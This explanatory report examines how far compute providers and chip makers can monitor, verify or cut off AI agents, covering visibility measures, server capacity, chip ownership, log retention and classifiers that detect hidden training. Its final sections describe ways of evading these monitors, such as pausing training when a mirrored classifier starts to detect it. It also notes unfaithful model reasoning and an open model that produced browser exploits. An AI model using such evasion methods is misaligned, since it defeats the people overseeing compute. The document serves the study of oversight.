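# Can chip makers and cloud providers verify or restrict what AI agents do?

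## What agents run on and who operates it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with limited supervision. For example, an agent booking a trip can search for flights, compare them, pay and add the dates to a calendar without anyone approving each step. Most agents in wide use combine a large language model with ordinary software. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Very few companies can make these chips. A few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

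Because only a handful of firms supply the hardware, some researchers who study the risks of agents have asked whether those firms could observe what agents do, prove it to others, or cut an agent off. How much a firm could do depends on which parts of an agent it runs, and this varies a good deal.

### From a request to a booked flight

The user's request goes first to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, which takes a high-level goal and repeatedly has a language model produce some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. For the flight, the scaffold puts the request, the results so far and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model.

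The model then computes a reply. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Accelerators in a data centre do the arithmetic, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen of them. The reply might be a call to an airline's booking system. The scaffold reads the reply, sends the call to the airline, and puts the answer into the next prompt.

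Each party along this path sees a different part of it. The deployer, the party that operates an AI system and offers it to users, has access to all inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them. The airline, a tool provider, sees only the calls that reach its own system and may not know that a program sent them.

The compute provider, the company that supplies and maintains the hardware, sees much less. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, list what a data-centre operator knows about a customer: how many chips it uses and of which type, when it uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Some of this is billing data, since cloud companies often charge by the chip-hour. None of it includes the flight's destination. The chip itself handles a stream of very low-level instructions, and it would be hard to tell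 from them that an agent is buying a ticket. The chip maker operates none of these layers once it has sold the chip. Even a reliable record of who holds which chips is still only a proposal in Sastry and colleagues' survey, which describes it as an international register.

### Three settings

The same company can fill several of these roles, or only one. Three arrangements cover most cases.

In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the provider runs the model and the customer sends requests to it. A model's developer delivers the model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that its Bedrock team operates. According to AWS's *data protection* page, the developer has no access to those accounts and so cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers. A travel company might build a booking agent on Bedrock with its own scaffold. Both firms are then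 deployers in Chan and colleagues' sense, because AWS deploys a model and the travel company deploys an agent. The prompts and answers on AWS's machines include the tool calls the model proposes and the results the scaffold sends back, but the scaffold carries out the calls elsewhere.

Whether the provider looks at any of this depends on its policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes a general model of "zero operator access" and lists exceptions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models from the AI company Anthropic, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what an automated classifier flags. AWS does not pass the material to Anthropic. Some enterprise customers have an exemption until the end of 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, a customer that refuses human review cannot call these models unless it obtains an exemption. Ansari (2026)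 reviewed vendors' documentation in *Beyond Training* and found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days.

A customer that rents servers from a cloud company chooses what runs on them. It can load an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and add its own scaffold. No outside company serves the model, so the customer is its own deployer, and the cloud company tracks only chips, hours and traffic.

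In the third setting, the user runs an open-weight agent on their own hardware, so there is no separate compute provider. The only outside parties are the chip seller, who dealt with the user once, and whoever runs the tools the agent calls.

A large AI developer can weaken this scheme by being both deployer and compute provider. Google trains models, offers them to the public and owns the data centres, and Meta supplies most of its own computing power. The firm that runs the hardware can in principle see everything, but nobody independent of the deployer is watching. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that compute providers act for regulators as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, raises this problem and holds that an AI company should not escape such duties by labelling its use "internal provisions". The problem is more pressing with agents, because a developer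 can put them to work inside the company before any customer sees them. Chan and colleagues count this as deployment too, and think that information about internal agents may matter most at organisations on which society depends, such as banks and cloud companies.

### Visibility, and why it rests on the deployer

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they examine three kinds of measures that would provide it.

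An agent identifier lets other parties recognize that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a short header on a request to a booking system or a watermark on an image, though a determined user can often remove watermarks. The identifier can also point to an "agent card" that lists, for example, safety test results for the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, and the people and companies responsible for it. A regulator that hears an agent is running a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

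In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what breaks the rules. The deployer does not have to keep any records, which matters to business customers with secrets. However, monitoring catches only what a program can recognise immediately, such as a breached spending cap or a leak of sensitive data. Some harms are also visible only across many agents, so a monitor may need to combine information about all of them. For example, a hundred agents that raise prices together may be colluding, even though nothing is odd about any one of them raising a price.

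Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later use. They help investigators trace an incident to its cause, and they can reveal slow damage that no live filter would catch. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Any bias might become apparent only when someone compares many companies, so the logs may have to outlast the agent. Activity logs are also the most intrusive of the measures, because a full log of an agent acting for someone is close to a record of that person's own activities.

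All of this requires access to what the agent reads and writes, which the deployer already has. Chan and colleagues add that the most capable models were available only through deployers, and that using a deployer is often easier than running a system oneself. Later evidence mostly supports them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It selected public products with large developers or wide interest, so the finding is weak evidence about agents that people assemble themselves. Being well placed to act also does not ensure that deployers do so. As far as public documentation shows, most of the 30 agents do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI.

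Agents are harder to monitor when no deployer serves them. A user can run an open-weight agent on rented machines or at home, or combine systems from several companies, none of which sees enough to be concerned. Someone with bad intentions might do this to avoid notice. The user is then responsible for monitoring, and Chan concedes in a blog post, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that self-monitoring does not prevent intentional misuse.

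Vast numbers of agents use a noticeable amount of computing power, which businesses usually rent. If a compute provider can identify a large deployment and tell that it consists of agents, it could ask the customer to prove that visibility measures are in place. The provider would not need to read anything itself.

A cloud provider can easily tell how large a deployment is from the customer's bill. Telling agents from other inference looks much harder with the information it has by default, because a popular chatbot also keeps many chips busy and produces steady traffic. Providers would also miss small deployments, and an agent on the user's own hardware has no provider that could check it. For those cases, Chan and colleagues look to tool providers. A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a trusted deployer, although an agent might get around this by using the bank's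 website as a human customer would.

### The case for governing through compute

Sastry and colleagues make the broader argument for governing AI through hardware. They name four properties of computing power, or "compute", that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack. Compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable in chips and in operations per second. Its supply is also concentrated. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and a single company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC relies on.

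Sastry and colleagues made this case mainly for training. They acknowledge that it is weaker for small deployments, and they cite the difficulty of finding every running copy of a model as a reason to regulate development. The rules that followed also focused on training. Ansari observes that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sets no such threshold for inference.

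Detectability is reduced most when the chips run agents. Inference accounts for most AI computing (Amazon once put it at 90 per cent of its own workload), but that total is spread across countless separate uses, and a few dozen chips do not stand out in a data centre with tens of thousands. Excludability depends on who owns the chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer, though the customer may then run the same open-weight model with a competitor. Users who own their chips have no provider that can cut them off.

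Inference compute is still quantifiable in chip-hours, but the amount is less informative than it is for training. Training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do, while some inferences do far more harm or good than others of the same size. Supply concentration carries over best from training to inference, at least for data-centre chips. It gives little control over the phones and home computers that can run smaller models, because so many different people own them.

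Smaller models are also improving. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites distillation, which trains a small model to retain much of a larger one's performance, as one reason inference is moving to local and privately controlled hardware. Heim and colleagues accept that the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling, and that this erodes detectability and excludability. But they argue that the most capable models will probably stay with a few actors for as long as more compute keeps increasing ability. This argument is reasonable for frontier agents and for large fleets of any kind, but it doesn't cover less capable agents that can already do damage.

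### Observing, verifying and restricting

Ansari distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement as three different powers that a cloud company or chip maker might have over agents. Discussions of what these companies can do often confuse the three.

Observing means gathering evidence about what a system is doing. A managed model service does this when it counts the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each request. Verifying means giving someone else good reason to believe the evidence. A regulator who receives the token counts has to trust the company that reported them. But with attestation, the hardware itself produces a signed statement about which software was loaded on it, and an outsider can check the signature. Restricting means limiting or stopping the system, for instance by suspending a running deployment.

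A company can have one of these powers without the others. The owner of a rented server can switch it off without knowing what it was running. The operator of a managed service may have complete logs but no way to convince a foreign government that they are genuine.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms of these kinds and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial production. This means that a major provider sells the underlying technology, which falls short of a working system of oversight. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater checked seven of them. The ratings cover the services of large commercial providers but not open-weight agents on private hardware. They also assume that the deployer cooperates, and Ansari judges none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

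## How much compute agents need and who holds it

Whether a cloud company can notice a customer's agents or cut them off depends on how many agents fit on one server and who owns the servers.

### Two ceilings for one server

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a model might have 1.05 trillion parameters and use 49 billion of them per token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the whole model takes up about 525 GB. A server with eight H100s has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of fast memory, so the model fits and leaves about 115 GB free.

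The chips' arithmetic sets one ceiling. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to 98 billion operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 20 per cent of this speed. The server then produces

8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.2 ÷ (98 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 16,000 tokens per second.

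If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 320 agents.

Memory sets the other limit, which is usually lower. To generate each token, a model needs intermediate results for every earlier token in its context, the text it is working from. Servers store these results in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that the chips don't have to recompute them. An agent's context grows quickly because every step adds to it, and a single tool call can return a whole file of source code. *Lachesis* (2026) puts the peak context of an agent workload at 29 times that of a conventional chatbot workload.

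The number of agents that fit into 115 GB depends on how long their contexts are and how compactly the model stores them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes recorded coding sessions with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) used a week of coding-agent records with a median input of 77,000 tokens.

Storage per token varies more. *EfficientAgent* (2026) lists a server that holds about 343,000 tokens of context in 67 GB for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 200 KB per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, needs much less. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two eight-chip servers that hold 22 million and 43 million tokens. If the difference comes entirely from the second server's extra memory, about 95 GB per chip, each token takes about 36 KB. The 115 GB would then hold the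 following numbers of agents.

| Storage per token | Agents at 27,000 tokens each | Agents at 77,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 KB (Qwen coding model) | 21 | 7 |
| 36 KB (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | about 120 | about 40 |

A direct measurement in *TripleKV* (2026) falls inside this range. The contexts of 20 agents, including agents waiting for a tool, took up 127 GiB (136 GB). At that rate the server has room for 17 agents. Its processors could handle the arithmetic for hundreds of agents, but on most of these assumptions its memory can hold only tens.

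### What benchmarks find

Published throughput figures are far higher than the estimated 16,000 tokens a second per server, or 2,000 per chip. The vLLM project (2026), which develops open-source software for running models, reports up to 130,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro under an agent workload. But that figure counts input as well as output, and most of what an agent's model handles is input it has seen before. Artificial Analysis also measures total throughput, and its count includes input that the server only fetches from its cache. The 130,000 figure therefore can't be used to test an estimate of how fast a server writes output. It does point to a gap in that estimate, which leaves out the work of reading new input.

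Counting agents directly is a better check. Artificial Analysis does this by replaying recorded coding sessions with increasing numbers of simultaneous agents. Nvidia's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro give the largest number of agents that can run while the service stays fast enough. The least demanding standard requires at least 30 tokens a second for three quarters of requests, and a first token within 10 seconds for 95 per cent. By that standard, the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more memory, supported 1.4 agents per chip, or 11 per eight-chip server. The ceiling of 320 is therefore nearly thirty times too high for this model on this generation of hardware, even though the benchmark requires less speed. Nvidia's newer GB300, in a system that links 72 chips, supported 57.5 agents per chip, or 460 for every eight.

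Nvidia was advertising the GB300 and had an incentive to show a large contrast, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs its own benchmark, supports the explanation. It found that the H200 can serve the same model to a few users at a competitive cost but lacks the memory for high throughput. It also ran newer eight-chip servers under loads of 196 agent sessions (B200 chips) and 384 (B300 chips). Roughly, an older server running a very large model can handle ten to a few tens of agents, and a new one can handle several hundred.

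These counts include idle agents. While an agent waits for a web page to load or a test to finish, the chips running its model can serve another agent. If agents spend half their time waiting, the arithmetic ceiling doubles from 320 to 640. The Artificial Analysis benchmark is conservative about waiting time, with a median tool delay of about one second. An agent waiting for a person's approval may be idle for hours.

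Waiting for a tool does not by itself free any memory. The server can keep the idle context on the chip, so that the next call can skip everything the model has already read, as *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) explains. Or it can move the context to cheaper memory and fetch it back later. *TripleKV* measured this second approach and found that the chip worked on only four to nine requests at a time, however many agents were active, and that on average up to half of the active agents were stalled until their contexts returned. Tool delays therefore let a server handle more agents only to the extent that it can move contexts in and out quickly.

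The word "agent" also has no fixed meaning in these counts. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines its unit as a live session, which may start several subagents that send requests at the same time. A provider that counted requests would therefore report a different number for the same customer than one that counted sessions.

### The contrast with training

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need almost five months to perform that many. The eight-chip server in the estimate above would need about 10,000 years.

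The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so they sit in one place or in a few closely linked ones. Servers that run separate agents don't need to be connected, so a customer could spread a thousand agents over many small accounts at several cloud companies, and no company would see anything larger than an ordinary business application.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, often called hyperscalers, own most AI computing power: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, converting other chips by their peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips of its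 own design.

Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, enough to run many agents but a small part of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a later estimate, based on customs records, of where chips went, regardless of who owns them. It places about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

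The remaining share, roughly 24 per cent, belongs to other owners, including smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI (now part of SpaceX), and other companies and institutions with their own servers. Unfortunately, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down this group, which includes the private owners whose agents no large provider could see. The data also cover leading AI chips and do not show how many agents run on gaming cards and laptops.

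Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used, rather than owned, in December 2025. The estimates combine research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (90% range) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google |
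| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so an outside company controls the hardware their agents run on, whereas Google, Meta and SpaceX would be supervising themselves. The outside company may also be a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

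The same analysis, which presents its estimates as tentative, finds that all five developers together probably had less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. It does not break down the rest, but lists smaller developers' products, open-weight language models, and systems that recommend content or generate images as likely uses. Hyperscalers still hold much of this remaining computing power. Google says that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and the cloud companies offer both open-weight and closed models as managed services.

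These figures are estimates based on financial reports, analysts' figures and disclosures about electric power. The stock of chips they describe tripled during 2025, so the shares will probably stay accurate for longer than the totals. If anything, the leading developers' share is rising. In the author's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40 per cent after two and a half years, and a larger part of all AI activity would then pass through a few companies' contracts.

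### How far open-weight models trail

People can run open-weight models privately, which matters because these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap in score is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the average lag was about three months, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

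The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning using photographs of furniture assembly. Averages over public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities if developers tune the models to those tests.

Still, the best open-weight models can do serious work as agents. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Such models can also do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, each costing roughly $1,000 and needing one click from the victim.

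Running a model of this kind requires no permission from its developer, but the largest ones need a server like the one in the estimate above. A home computer can run only a much smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent in July 2025 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions on which OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

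This does not show a year's delay for agents, because a long task takes much more memory than answering a science question. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model fills half of the card's 32 GB. At 200 KB per token, the other half holds about 80,000 tokens, enough for one coding agent with a context of median length. *AgentServe* (2026) found that six agents built on small models filled a 24 GB card when each had a context of only 4,096 tokens. The paper's stated aim was to study modest local agents, which it describes as unlikely to sustain long coding work.

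Several cards can handle more work than one. *EfficientAgent* used pools of 16 coding agents, and its test machines included one with eight RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards from 2020. A small company or a determined hobbyist could own such a machine.

### Which agents pass through a large provider

Agents that rely on a closed model almost always use a large provider's data centre to run the model, even when the scaffold runs on somebody's laptop. Most prominent products work this way, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Open-weight agents on rented machines also use a provider, which may be a hyperscaler or a small cloud company in another country. Agents on privately owned hardware, such as a home computer or a Chinese company's own data centre, don't need a cloud provider.

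Those who favour control through providers can point out that running agents in large numbers takes a data centre. By Nvidia's figures, a million coding agents running at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro would need over 17,000 GB300 chips and about 16 megawatts for the chips alone. With H200s, they would need about 700,000 chips. The newest closed models are also available only through their providers for at least some months, when new abilities may be most dangerous because defenders have had no time to prepare.

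The opposing view is that harm rarely requires a million agents. Ten thousand would need about 175 GB300 chips, which fit into three racks that a medium-sized company could buy, and the Firefox attacks cost about as much as a laptop. Customers also have a strong incentive to leave closed models. vLLM's developers put the cost of serving three large open-weight models at between a fifteenth and a hundredth of what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5. This compares a cost with a price, and the developers have software to promote, but even a much smaller saving would attract customers.

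Better hardware and software let each unit of computing power run more agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fleet of a given size therefore becomes easier to hide or to own outright. But demand may absorb the gain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would keep very large fleets dependent on whoever has the most chips.

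On this evidence, large providers are well placed to control the biggest fleets and the newest closed models. They can control a smaller group of agents with a given ability only until an open-weight model matches that ability, which in 2026 has taken about four to seven months.

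## What cloud providers can see of their customers' agents

Cloud companies collect data about their customers to send bills, maintain machines and stop fraud, and some of this data is also relevant to agents. The table below lists the kinds of data from least to most intrusive. An agent on the user's own hardware has no cloud provider, so the last column lists what other outside companies know.

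| Data | Managed model service | Rented machines | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The account holder | The account holder | The seller may know the first buyer |
| Chip-hours | Only the provider's own total | Exact, from the bill | Nobody knows |
| Network traffic and power | Traffic between scaffold and model | Volume, timing and outside addresses; power per server | Internet and electricity companies see totals |
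| Requests and tokens | Exact counts | A rough ceiling | Nobody knows |
| Tool calls | Calls the model proposes and results the scaffold returns | Outgoing connections, if the scaffold runs there | Each tool provider sees the calls it receives |
| Content | Everything sent to the model, if policy allows | Nothing in normal operation | Nobody sees it |

### Identity, bills and traffic

Providers hold customers' names, phone numbers, bank details and the IP addresses they log in from, and sometimes copies of identity documents. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies, warns that customers can fake much of this. Banks have the same problem with high-risk customers, and sometimes commission an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. A cloud provider could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to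 train a frontier model.

Agents are harder for cloud providers to monitor than training runs. Ansari points out that inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software, whereas a training customer commits to one long job. Managed services identify the account behind each request, but this falls short of a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls it. An account name gives investigators someone to ask after an incident, but it doesn't show what an agent does. The account holder may also be serving thousands of users unknown to the provider.

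Bills for rented machines are more reliable, because customers can hardly use a chip without the provider knowing. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time rented gives an upper limit on everything the customer can have run. For example, eight H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most

8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

This is about 1/500 of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the customer can't have trained a model above the threshold on those machines. But the bill doesn't show whether the customer ran agents. The same server could have hosted a few dozen agents, a chatbot, or an image generator.

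A provider can estimate actual use from readings taken inside the server, instead of relying on the upper limit. Chips count the instructions they execute and the data they move to and from memory. Power use shows whether a server is busy, though it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

The provider also runs the network, so it can see which outside addresses a server contacts, when, and how much data passes. If the scaffold runs on the rented server, its tool calls travel over that network. The provider could see a booking agent contact airlines and payment companies, for example, but encryption would normally hide the content of its requests. If the scaffold runs on a laptop and only the model runs in the data centre, the provider sees only a connection to the laptop, as it would for a person using a chatbot. A customer who wanted to avoid notice could easily set up an agent this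 way.

### Requests, tool calls and content

In a managed model service, every request produces a usage record. Ansari surveyed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four count input and output tokens. They also report separately how much input came from the cache and how many tokens the model used for reasoning before it answered.

Agents should leave a recognisable pattern in these records. Each step sends the whole context again, so the input is long, mostly cached and much larger than the output. The requests may also continue all night. This pattern is inferred from how agents work, not from experiments. But a lawyer questioning a chatbot about a long contract would produce similar token counts. On rented machines, the customer's own software counts the tokens, and the provider can only estimate the maximum number from the hardware.

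Tool calls are better evidence of an agent. A developer who uses a managed service normally sends the model a structured list of tools, and the model replies with the name of a tool and the details of the call. The provider can therefore see, for example, that a model tried to buy a ticket and at what price. It cannot tell whether the scaffold made the purchase or whether the result it sent back was true. Developers can also leave out the structured list and have the model write its next action as ordinary text, and then the provider would have to read the text to find the call.

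A provider can see more of what an agent does when the agent's tools run on the provider's machines, because the provider could then record the actions themselves. According to Ansari, OpenAI supplies an isolated environment in which agents can run code and edit files, while Anthropic's tool for operating a computer relies on an environment that the customer sets up.

Prompts and answers are the most revealing data. If its policy allows, the provider of a managed service can follow a task from the first instruction to the result, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. That reasoning can be misleading, and Ansari cites experiments in which models' explanations did not reflect how they had reached their answers. The provider also sees only the text that passes through its own service, so when an agent uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of its work.

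*Governing Through the Cloud* reports that providers look at the code or data on rented machines only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. Customers can block even this access with trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

### How long managed services keep records

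A provider can investigate past activity only if it has kept a record. The standard retention period is 30 days at OpenAI and 90 at Google, according to documentation that Ansari saved on 22 May 2026.

OpenAI offers customers two ways to reduce the data it keeps. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, which requires OpenAI's approval, it excludes customer content from its abuse monitoring logs. Under Zero Data Retention, it also stops storing responses for developers to retrieve later.

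Google has a separate 60-day tier for certain powerful models in contexts where the same ability could serve attack or defence. The tier includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Claude Fable, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later. Google always records administrative changes to an account, but it records who accessed data only if the customer turns this on. For other companies' models, Google can also log full requests and responses to a database table that the customer owns, so the customer controls the most complete record of what its agents did.

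Retention periods of one to three months are long enough to investigate an attack that somebody notices quickly. For gradual harm, such as bias in a hiring agent, investigators would depend on the deployer's own logs. A provider that retains no data can rely only on real-time monitoring.

### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* rates how feasible each of its four roles for compute providers was in 2024.

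| Role | Task | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and their use of hardware | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Check customers' identity | Likely feasible with a rigorous process |
| Verifier | Recognise large-scale training or inference | Likely feasible |
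| Verifier | Estimate how much compute a job used | Feasible for large jobs |
| Verifier | Check the code or data in a job | Not possible without seeing the code or data |
| Enforcer | Cut off an account | Highly feasible |
| Enforcer | Cut off a particular model or a model that behaves dangerously | Not possible without seeing the code or data |

These ratings are the judgement of eight researchers, not trial results. They cover customers who use compute on the scale of frontier AI. The paper leaves out services that offer ready-made models, so the table mainly describes rented machines.

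Almost all of an agent's conduct falls under the tasks rated impossible. The paper's example of dangerous behaviour is an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider that rents out machines could shut down the responsible account after someone else reported the worm, but would be unlikely to detect the worm from bills and power readings. In a managed service, the provider already runs the model and handles the text, so the main obstacle to seeing what an agent does is the provider's own policies and promises to customers.

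### How workload classification works

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a machine is running from outside signals such as power use or network traffic. It appeals to regulators and customers alike because the provider doesn't have to read anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how a provider could use it to recognise frontier training:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
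2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records signals such as chip utilisation and traffic between servers.
3. It uses these labelled recordings to set thresholds or to train a classifier, and then tests the result.
4. When a customer wants one of the configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for.
5. The provider runs the classifier to check the customer's answer, and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

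Frontier training should stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Chip count alone rules out nearly every customer, but it wouldn't narrow the search for agents, because any server that can run a capable model can also run an agent.

The paper argues that splitting a training job among several providers to avoid notice is impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above what the current generation uses, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and make their data centres work together. The argument doesn't apply to agents, which a customer can spread over many small accounts.

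### Experiments on telling training from inference

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling AI workloads apart on an MIT dataset. It cautions that researchers mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

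Three studies from 2026 go further, each using a different kind of measurement. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as temperature, power draw and memory in use, sampled once a second. The data covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the rest.

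That false-alarm rate matters when few customers are training models in secret. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are doing so. At these rates, the provider would flag all 10 and about 300 innocent customers. It could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss some of the secret training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier with 20 families of disguise. In the hardest tests, the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. One method ran a copy of that version and paused training whenever the copy began to detect it. Even after the researchers retrained the classifier on other disguises, it caught only 43 to 87 per cent of training hidden by methods of this kind that it had not been trained on.

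All these results depend on genuine readings. A provider can trust the readings when its own software runs beneath the customer's. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and supply all the software themselves, so they could send false readings unless the hardware prevented it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief drop in power use when the chip updates the model's parameters. Power use drops because moving data to and from memory limits the speed of this step.

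The disguise that worked best combined long stretches of ordinary inference with a form of fine-tuning that changes only a few parameters. It reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but detection rose to at least 98 per cent when the researchers added a rule that looks for the drop in power. The disguises tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. All the recordings come from one chip, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. An inspector would also need physical access to the servers.

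A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power during large training runs, as chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. The cycle's speed drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

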